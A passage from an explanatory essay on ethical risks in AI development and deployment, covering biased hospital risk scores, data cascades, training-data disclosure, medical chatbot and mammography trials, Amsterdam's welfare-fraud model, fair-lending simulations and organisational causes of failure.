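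Both results can be true because care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Every patient in the study had insurance, but insurance does not provide transport to a clinic or time off work. Trust may also matter. In a separate trial that assigned Black patients to doctors at random, those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

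Greater accuracy would not have helped. Suppose a hospital spends $1,000 a year on each illness of a white patient and $800 on each illness of a Black patient. A perfect predictor of cost would give the same score, $4,000, to a white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five.

Comparing selection rates would have been misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 18% of those above the cut-off, so an auditor checking demographic parity might have concluded that the tool favoured them. They were overrepresented because they were sicker, but their share would have been much larger if the tool had selected patients by illness.

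According to Kroll and colleagues, the developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of target could cause it. Cost was a reasonable choice in some ways, because insurance claims record it well, sicker people's care usually costs more, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used tools of this kind by how well they predicted cost.

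Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different target, and tested them on patients whose records they had not used in training.

| Target the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
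| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

When the model predicted illness instead of total cost, the share of Black patients among those it selected nearly doubled. It also found fewer of the most expensive patients, and a hospital has to decide how much that matters.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores would have made the figure 18.3%, which is not significantly different. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

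The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept the same patients, inputs and training method but changed the target to a combination of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

That figure comes from a first experiment, not from hospitals using a new product. The researchers measured the bias by counting illnesses, and the new target included health, so some improvement was to be expected.

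Illness is an imperfect target too. Doctors can diagnose only the patients they see, so people with poor access to care may be sicker than their records show. The sickest patients may also not be the ones the programme helps most. Obermeyer and colleagues say that health systems assume they are, because predicting who will benefit is much harder than predicting who will be ill.

The tool's developers could have run the mathematical test that exposed this bias. But they would first have had to question their choice of prediction target and obtain medical records as well as insurance claims.

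### How early faults in data grow

Obermeyer and colleagues traced the harm to one decision, but other projects fail through a series of smaller faults, such as a badly set sensor or a missing note. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) calls such a series a "data cascade", in which early data problems compound and cause damage later.

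The researchers, who worked at Google, interviewed 53 people for about 75 minutes each between May and July 2020. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East or West Africa. All were building AI for purposes where mistakes could hurt people or other living things, such as cancer diagnosis, lending and wildlife protection. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one data cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

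| Cause | Interviewees affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable physical conditions | 54.7% | Weather shifts a roadside camera, and the model fails to detect traffic violations |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | A team predicts where poachers will strike from records that omit most attacks |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | Field staff leave a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
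| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | A robotics team loses four months of medical data after partners change its format |

Accuracy scores often miss these faults because developers usually test a model on records held back from the same dataset. If the dataset omits most poaching attacks, the test records do too. The model can then score well even though patrols can be sent to the wrong places, leaving other areas exposed. In that project, the developers discovered what was missing after patrollers challenged the predictions. Some cascades took two or three years to appear.

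Interviewees generally knew that good data mattered, but papers about new models earned citations and helped people get jobs, while careful data work was hard to track and seldom earned recognition. The paper's title quotes an interviewee who worked on health care in India. Clients expected impressive results and were reluctant to pay for data collection, so some developers focused on raising performance scores for demonstrations.

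The interviewees' training had not prepared them for data work either, because university courses mostly used clean, ready-made datasets. On the job, 74% had to collect data from scratch, and some gave up on projects as a result. Careful records could prevent large losses. One team working at sea saved most of a rare dataset because its field notes were detailed enough to include the time of a lunch break.

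The 92% is not an estimate of how often AI projects in general go wrong, because the researchers found some interviewees through personal contacts and relied on their accounts without observing the projects. The interviews also predate the spread of chatbots. But the neglect the interviewees described is consistent with Rismani and colleagues' finding that only a small share of ethics measures examine data. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) observe in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* that efforts to reduce bias in health care have mostly modified models, with little substantive work on the data.

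### Consent and data work

A better test can reveal a bad target or a missing group, but no test of a model can reveal whether its developer had permission to use the data. Suppose two companies train chatbots on the same files by the same procedure, but only one asked the writers for permission. The two chatbots could have identical parameters, so they would get the same score on any measure of accuracy, fairness or privacy.

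*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can find out by querying a model whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether a company accurately reported its data workers' pay. These workers label examples, filter out disturbing material and judge models' answers. The paper cites investigative reporting which found that Kenyan workers labelling data for large AI companies did traumatising work without job security.

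Sambasivan and colleagues heard of nurses, farmers and wildlife patrollers who collected data for AI projects on top of their usual jobs, without adequate pay for it. One community health worker in India earned 3,000 rupees a month and stopped trying to collect good data because it never raised her salary. A few field workers made data up. High payments could also distort the data by encouraging people to collect too many examples of one kind.

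Poor working conditions for annotators can reduce the accuracy of their labels, but accurate labels don't show that conditions are good. An annotator who spends all day reading descriptions of violence may label every one correctly, but the harm to her is a problem even if it never affects the model.

### What developers disclose about training data

Outsiders cannot learn these facts from the model itself, so they depend on companies to disclose them. Stanford HAI reports that major gaps remain in what companies disclose about training data. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies' openness about their models, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

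The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, though the European Commission's AI Office could enforce it only from August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a January 2026 search found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements.

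The search found four summaries from smaller providers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that was not labelled as a summary. Blankvoort and colleagues scored all five with 242 checks. The summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss models, scored 92.9% for transparency, and the Phi-4 document scored 33.3%. In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered the question of whether public data had been used in training with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The scores measure how well a provider completed the form, not whether it treated people properly. The Apertus result shows that a developer can complete the form well.

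Even a complete summary may not tell someone whether a model was trained on her photograph. She needs a way to check the dataset for it, and Shen and colleagues found no policy that requires developers to provide one. Questioning the model is a poor substitute because a model can retain material without ever reproducing it, and it can sometimes reproduce a passage that was not in its training data.

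The working conditions of data labellers get even less attention. Shen and colleagues compare the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and AB 2013, California's 2024 law on training data. They find that none of the three requires disclosure of who labelled the data or what those people earned, and they want lawmakers to add such a requirement.

Honest disclosure can also be costly for a developer, because admitting that it used copyrighted books gives their authors evidence for a lawsuit. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the general consumer law that probably applies allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure rule.

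*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) finds a similar weakness in copyright policy. Transparency rules are the most common measure in the documents it examines, but they require less disclosure than enforcement would need. The European Parliament has called for an itemised list of every protected work used in training. None of the proposals, including this one, would require a developer to measure how much a particular work influenced a model's output. In the copyright case *In re OpenAI*, the court ordered disclosure of output logs, not training data.

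### Which faults a change to the model can correct

A defender of the model-level approach can reply that developers do not need perfect data, because they can correct the model. This is often true when a group is underrepresented. Suppose a dataset has 900 records from group A and 100 from group B. If the developers count each record from B nine times, the two groups will have equal total weight in training. Shen and colleagues even say that representative data are neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model.

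Reweighting has limits, though. The model still learns about group B from only 100 people, and if they all live in one city, the model may not work for people elsewhere. The method also assumes that the records are accurate. If the records understate what people in group B can do, giving those records more weight makes the model learn the error more thoroughly.

Developers can also correct for historical bias, as Google did with its image results. The correction may be technically easy, but someone has to decide what the results should look like, and they cannot determine that from data about today's chief executives.

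A wrong target is harder to correct in the model. Giving Black patients more weight would have helped the hospital's tool predict their costs, which it already did well. A lower cut-off for Black patients would have brought more of them into the programme. But to set it, the hospital would have needed information about their health, which it could have used to train a model to predict health instead. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that fixing this kind of bias requires better labels rather than a new statistical technique.

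Changing a model does not make up for using people's data without their consent. A filter can stop a chatbot from repeating someone's private messages, but the company has still used them without permission. Developers can try to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model, although Shen and colleagues note that such methods do not guarantee how its output will change. Deleting the records and retraining from scratch would keep them out of the new model, but the company would still have to deal with the people whose data it took and any annotators it had underpaid.

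## Ethical risks in deployment

A model trained on good data can still harm people once it is in use. A lender could train its loan tool on accurate records, collected with consent, and still harm applicants in ways that a test on old records would miss. Loan officers may ignore a sound score or follow a bad one. This year's applicants may differ from the people in the records. The lender's decisions also affect applicants' finances, which changes the records used to train the next version of the model.

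### Members of the public using medical chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether chatbots help the public respond to symptoms, with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, another used Meta's Llama 3, and a third used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website.

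Each participant worked through one or two of ten scenarios, whose causes ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also tested the models on the scenarios without participants.

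| Model | Right action, model alone | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned by the model in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used a model chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases and named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5%. The control group chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

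Bean and colleagues attribute the gap to information lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, users left important symptoms out of their first message, and only seven of those 16 users mentioned more later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

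Participants then had trouble using what the models told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Cheaper tests would not have predicted how poorly people did when using the models. The researchers gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where its users scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and they did badly on different scenarios than real people did.

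The participants were not ill and may have tried less hard than someone with a real headache. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether their users would benefit.

Trials with medically trained users have had mixed results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without one. Medical training alone does not explain when people benefit. It may have helped the students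 know which symptoms to report and recognise the right answer, but Goh's doctors had the same advantages.

### Whether human review catches errors

Many organisations promise that a person will check the model's output before anyone acts on it. This works only if the person notices errors. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

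Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

AI software can mislead reviewers when it fails to flag a problem. In one study, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked without the AI and 39% when they worked with it. They apparently took the lack of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer.

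These are small laboratory studies, and the advice in them was wrong far more often than radiologists would find in practice. They show that reviewers can be misled but don't measure how often this happens in a clinic. The problem is also not specific to machines, since doctors in a further experiment did about equally badly when the same wrong advice was attributed to a human expert.

Training is a common remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. In one trial, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model. Those given deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The course therefore did not make doctors immune to such errors, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because all of them had taken it. Explanations from the software may not help much. Sánchez notes that a persuasive explanation can increase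 trust without making it easier to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Even an attentive reviewer cannot detect some failures by checking one output at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time cannot calculate either figure. Similarly, a loan officer could question one odd score but would probably not notice that the tool scores a whole district too low, and might still take the blame for the refusals.

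### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam expected many of these problems when it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The Netherlands had good reason for caution because officials using an algorithm had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can send a suspicious one to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases and save €2.4 million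 a year.

The city chose a type of model that let staff inspect its calculations. The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, compares four fairness measures for the original model. The city would not release individual records because of data protection law, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals.

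| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags (compared under demographic parity) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged people whom it flags wrongly (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group whom it flags wrongly (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with sound applications whom it flags (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

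Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model on three of the four measures, but the false discovery rate showed the reverse. The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This choice is defensible, but it makes the gap between the groups look small. The gap is four percentage points on this measure and 18 on the false positive rate, which matters most to an applicant who has done nothing wrong.

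The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which is unusual, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

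To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. Among the past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among the cases that had not, they did the reverse. This almost closed the gap in false positive share between the two groups, but it widened the gap in the false discovery rate. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which nobody had tried to correct.

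The corrected model screened all incoming applications in a live pilot from June to August 2023. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, describes the planned human review. One employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. Staff also had training and written instructions on not trusting the model too much. The entry, written before the results were in, describes the model as better than staff at choosing cases and more even-handed on almost all sensitive characteristics.

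In the pilot, Smart Check wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The original model had the opposite biases. The number of investigations mostly rose, but flagged applications were about as likely to deserve investigation as those caseworkers had selected.

A mismatch between the training data and real applications explains part of the failure. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. If half of the training cases and 7% of real applications deserve investigation, and the two sets are otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real chance of about 9%, rather than the intended 56%. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

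The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from earlier ones, or the weights that balanced the old data may have overcorrected the new data. It is also unclear how the bias compared with that of human screening at the time, because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' first check.

Some of the people Smart Check would screen had opposed it for reasons largely unrelated to its error rates. In autumn 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. In response to the council's comments, the city used fewer facts about applicants and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of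 applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved the project, and it went ahead.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council was too emotional ever to support the plan. The caseworkers were biased too, so rejecting the model did not guarantee fair treatment. Still, reweighting could not have resolved the council's objection, which would have applied even to a perfectly unbiased model. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions, in which even a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

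The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city abandoned the whole project in autumn 2024, after spending hundreds of thousands of euros. The responsible AI process led the city to measure the results and stop, though it did not produce a usable model.

### How a fair loan policy can lower credit scores

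If Smart Check had stayed in use, the city would have used its flags to choose whom to investigate, and the next version would have been trained on those cases. Such a feedback loop can hide an error indefinitely. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the first starts with 60 of the city's 100 patrols. If police record crime in proportion to patrols, the first district will account for 60% of recorded crime. A model that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime will send it 60 patrols again, and the next year's records will make that allocation look correct.

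Decisions can also change the people themselves. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, ask what happens to a group's credit scores after a bank adopts a fairness criterion. In their simulations, a borrower's score rises by 75 points if she repays and falls by 150 if she defaults. If ρ is her chance of repaying, the expected change in her score is:

Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

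This is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds. For a whole group, the average change is:

Δμ = Σ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the expected change for a borrower with that score. The sum runs over all scores. People who get no loan keep the same score.

If the bank earns one unit on a repaid loan and loses four on a default, it expects to profit only when the probability of repayment, ρ, is above 80%. This is stricter than the cut-off above which a borrower's score should rise on average, so a bank that maximises profit lends only to people whose scores should rise. Liu and colleagues prove that such a bank never lowers a group's average score, provided that it has more to lose from a risky loan than the borrower does.

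Demographic parity can change this. Suppose a bank has 900 applicants from group A, of whom 540 have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest a 30% chance. Group B has 100 applicants:

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group B | Expected score change for each borrower |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +52.5 |
| 70% | 20 | +7.5 |
| 30% | 60 | −82.5 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to 60% of group A and 20% of group B, and group B's average score rises by 10.5 points. Under demographic parity, the bank does best by approving 60% of each group, because group A brings in most of the profit. This policy satisfies the fairness criterion exactly, but the bank now lends to 60 people in group B, including 20 who will probably default, and the group's average score falls by 4.5 points.

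Lending to 40 people in group B would have raised its average score by 12 points, more than either policy. Liu and colleagues propose maximising the group's later scores while limiting the bank's lost profit. In the example, this would cost the bank 10 units of profit, compared with 60 under demographic parity. Mathematical methods can therefore address this kind of delayed harm, but only if someone can predict how a loan will change a borrower's finances.

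Liu and colleagues also ran simulations with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When the ratio was ten to one, the bank lent more cautiously and the average did not fall. Requiring equal true positive rates did not lower the average in either case, although Liu and colleagues prove that it can under other conditions.

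The simulations show that fairness rules can hurt borrowers, but they are not evidence that the rules have done so. They assume the size of the score changes and cover only one round of lending. They also treat being refused a loan as harmless, although someone who cannot borrow to repair her car may lose her job. If the bank underestimates how reliably a group repays, fairness criteria are less likely to lower that group's scores, because some of the people who look like bad risks are good ones.

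### When people and AI did better together

Deployment can also go well. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Swedish researchers that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

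| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women whom screening correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading. The cancers found between screenings matter most for safety, since they include those that a single tired reader might have missed. The AI group had 82 of these cancers and the control group had 93. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers aimed to show that AI would not increase the rate by more than 20%. Their 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so they narrowly met that target.

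The trial could establish this because it compared two complete ways of working. If radiologists relied too heavily on the software, their mistakes would count against the software. Dratsch's experiment suggests that some probably did, but the software seems to have been right often enough to make up for those mistakes. The control group also let the researchers compare the results directly with ordinary screening over the same period, a comparison Amsterdam's pilot lacked. Because the researchers followed the women for two years, they could count cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed at first.

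The trial's design cannot separate the effect of marking suspicious areas from the effect of giving high-risk cases a second reader. All the women lived in Sweden, the radiologists were fairly experienced, and the researchers did not record ethnicity or measure deaths from breast cancer. But *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two non-randomized studies in which AI support increased cancer detection by 17% and 18%, so the benefit is probably not confined to this trial.

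Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can easily check its output. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot, while checking a chatbot's diagnosis may take as much thought as making one. This would explain why AI helped more in mammography than when the public used chatbots, though the success of the rheumatology students shows that people can also benefit from AI on more open-ended tasks.

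The benefit of AI software may also depend on keeping it running. In a trial with 685 patients, software that points out growths during a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel) raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a possible precursor of cancer from 40.4% to 54.8%. But after four Polish centres introduced such software, their doctors' detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so a change in patients could explain the drop. If the doctors did lose some skill, they would be less able to check the software or manage without it.

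The software changes too. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of its model. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Although the newer version appears better, it also changes which women get a second reader, and the trial did not test that arrangement.

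## Ethical risks in the organisation

The organisation that makes or uses a model determines whether anyone tests a new version before people rely on it. Staff may know how to run the test and want to, but skip it because the launch date is fixed or because they think another team has done it.

Suppose the firm that sells the loan tool has promised a lender an update by 1 March. In February a data engineer notices the repayment records from one district look odd and needs two weeks to find out why. Her manager, whose bonus depends on delivering on time, asks her to write a note for the compliance team and carry on. The compliance team's job is to compare error rates between men and women, and these look normal. The lender's officers assume the firm has checked its data. Everyone has done their job, but the tool still underrates applicants from that district.

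Long reporting lines make warnings more likely to get lost, even when managers are fairly conscientious. If warnings have to pass through four managers, and each passes on 80% of those they receive, only about 41% will reach the person who can stop the launch.

### Six lessons from past disasters

Kroll and colleagues looked for causes of this kind in studies of industrial and financial disasters. They drew six lessons, which they call "unlearned" because they see the same conditions in AI companies today.

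| Lesson | What goes wrong | How it can appear in AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | People underestimate a risk, often because each team knows only part of it | A company treats a good benchmark score as proof of safety |
| Incentives | Rewards for growth or speed outweigh safety | Safety reviewers have no power to block a release |
| Permanent rush cultures | Staff make up for delays by cutting safety work | Firms release unfinished products that customers come to depend on |
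| No bad news | Staff hide problems, or managers ignore them | Managers sideline research on harm |
| Safe components do not imply safe systems | Parts that each work correctly interact badly | A firm relies on filters and certified models without examining the whole |
| Kick the can | Designers leave hard decisions to operators, who then take the blame | A firm adds a human reviewer and blames that person for errors |

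The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. A few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures the rockets were designed for, but pressures at NASA and its contractor led them to launch anyway. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a "normalization of deviance" at NASA, in which people accept a fault as normal because nothing has visibly gone wrong yet.

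Silicon Valley Bank's risk department also had a warning when its stress test showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed when customers rushed to withdraw their money. Kroll and colleagues see the same hostility to bad news at Meta, whose chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". Frances Haugen, a former employee, testified that Meta's researchers had found that Instagram's algorithms affected teenage girls' mental health, and that the company systematically ignored the findings.

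Early factory owners and machine designers blamed injuries on careless workers. Designers later built machines that would not run until the worker had taken the necessary safety step. Kroll and colleagues think AI firms are repeating the older practice. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle, after its software failed to recognise her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. People who only supervise a machine also tend to grow complacent, which adds to the problems with human review seen in the radiology experiments.

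### How far the comparison holds

The paired industrial and AI cases do not always match. For poor risk perception, Kroll and colleagues pair the Challenger disaster with the hospital tool that predicted costs instead of illness. NASA's engineers saw the danger but lost the argument, whereas the tool's developers overlooked the danger, so a stronger right to object would not have helped them. For rush culture, the industrial example is Chernobyl, where operators delayed a safety test until late at night so that the reactor could keep supplying factories that had production quotas to meet, and the late shift did not recognise the hazard this created. The AI counterpart is only a general observation that companies hurry to release products before their competitors.

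Some differences between AI and heavy industry also limit the comparison. An exploding shuttle is clearly a disaster, but people may dispute whether a refused loan was unfair, and the applicant may never find out. AI companies therefore get less feedback from their failures than airlines do. Investigators also have less evidence. Aircraft carry flight recorders, while software teams rarely systematically record why they changed a requirement, except in heavily regulated fields such as medical devices. However, a company can restore an earlier version of a chatbot in a day, which is impossible with a reactor. This is a fair reason to accept more risk with a chatbot, though restoring the old version does not undo harm already done to users.

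Kroll and colleagues argue that the methods of older industries can work for software even though it changes often. Large internet platforms change constantly and still rarely fail, partly because their engineers can delay new features after too many outages. But a platform loses money whenever it is offline, while a lender may lose little by refusing an applicant who would have repaid, so the lender has less reason to limit itself in this way. Kroll and colleagues accept this point and conclude that regulation or outside pressure has to motivate firms when their own interests do not.

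### What practitioners report

Disasters show what these conditions can lead to. Researchers have mostly studied whether the conditions are common in AI work by asking the people who do it.

*Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with 21 scientists and engineers at one research institute, held between February and April 2021. Ten worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five on land and water. Each interviewee received a summary of Australia's eight ethics principles beforehand. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, fairness in ten and human-centred values in three.

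The main finding was that teams treated risk assessment as something to do once and forget. One interviewee described a long and careful privacy assessment that took place at only one point in the project. A model that keeps learning from new data can develop risks that an assessment at the start would not have found. Another interviewee asked when anyone has a complete assessment of a system that changes over time. A third thought explanations were needed only until he knew the system worked most of the time.

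Teams also left ethical requirements out or stated them too vaguely to check. The leader of one project, which forecast the yield of a grass species, presented the environmental benefit as part of the objective. The interviewee felt good about working on the project, but a tester could not verify the benefit as stated. A checkable requirement might have specified how much less fertiliser farmers should use after two seasons with the forecasts.

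These interviewees worked mostly on research projects, so they may have had less reason than a company to plan for years of use. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews from late 2019 with people closer to products. The 26 practitioners, 21 of them in the United States, worked at 19 organisations. All did work related to responsible AI, in jobs that included law, engineering, policy and product management.

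Eleven of the 26 interviewees did this work on top of their official jobs, and 14 did it alone. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model about to go into use. Most organisations acted when the press or a regulator pushed them, and some interviewees learned to use this by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?"

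Most interviewees also struggled to show that their work had achieved anything. Companies judged them by figures such as clicks, new users or revenue, none of which rises when a harm is prevented. A few resorted to arguing that it is cheaper to fix a problem before launch than after. Without better measures, the volunteers also had trouble getting credit for the work in their performance reviews. One data scientist had seen ethical concerns but found it hard to raise them between managers and the responsible AI team, and said, "More senior people are making the decisions."

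Rakova and colleagues then presented their early results at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary company with these problems. Several groups said that someone must first be able to ask whether the company should build the system at all, and that if the answer is no, work must stop regardless of other considerations.

People whose job is to raise ethical concerns may tend to see the rest of the company as an obstacle. Ordinary engineers give a surprisingly similar account.

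### Ethics as someone else's task

Programmers divide large systems into modules, self-contained parts that one person can change without knowing how the others work. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, asked 27 AI engineers how this affects their sense of responsibility. The engineers worked at companies, at universities or on open-source projects across four continents, and all but one were men. They consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but almost always thought preventing it was the job of someone outside their team.

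Their reasons varied with their distance from the final product. Engineers who built general tools said the tools could serve any purpose. One compared himself to someone who builds machines that make pipes, which a customer then turns into gun barrels, and said, "I didn't make the gun". Another had combined existing components into a demonstration of machine translation. He did not take full responsibility for the components, because others had written them, and he expected whoever deployed the software to deal with biased translations. A third engineer worked much closer to the final use, leading a team that built virtual-reality software for defence clients. He was glad that programme managers dealt with the clients, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

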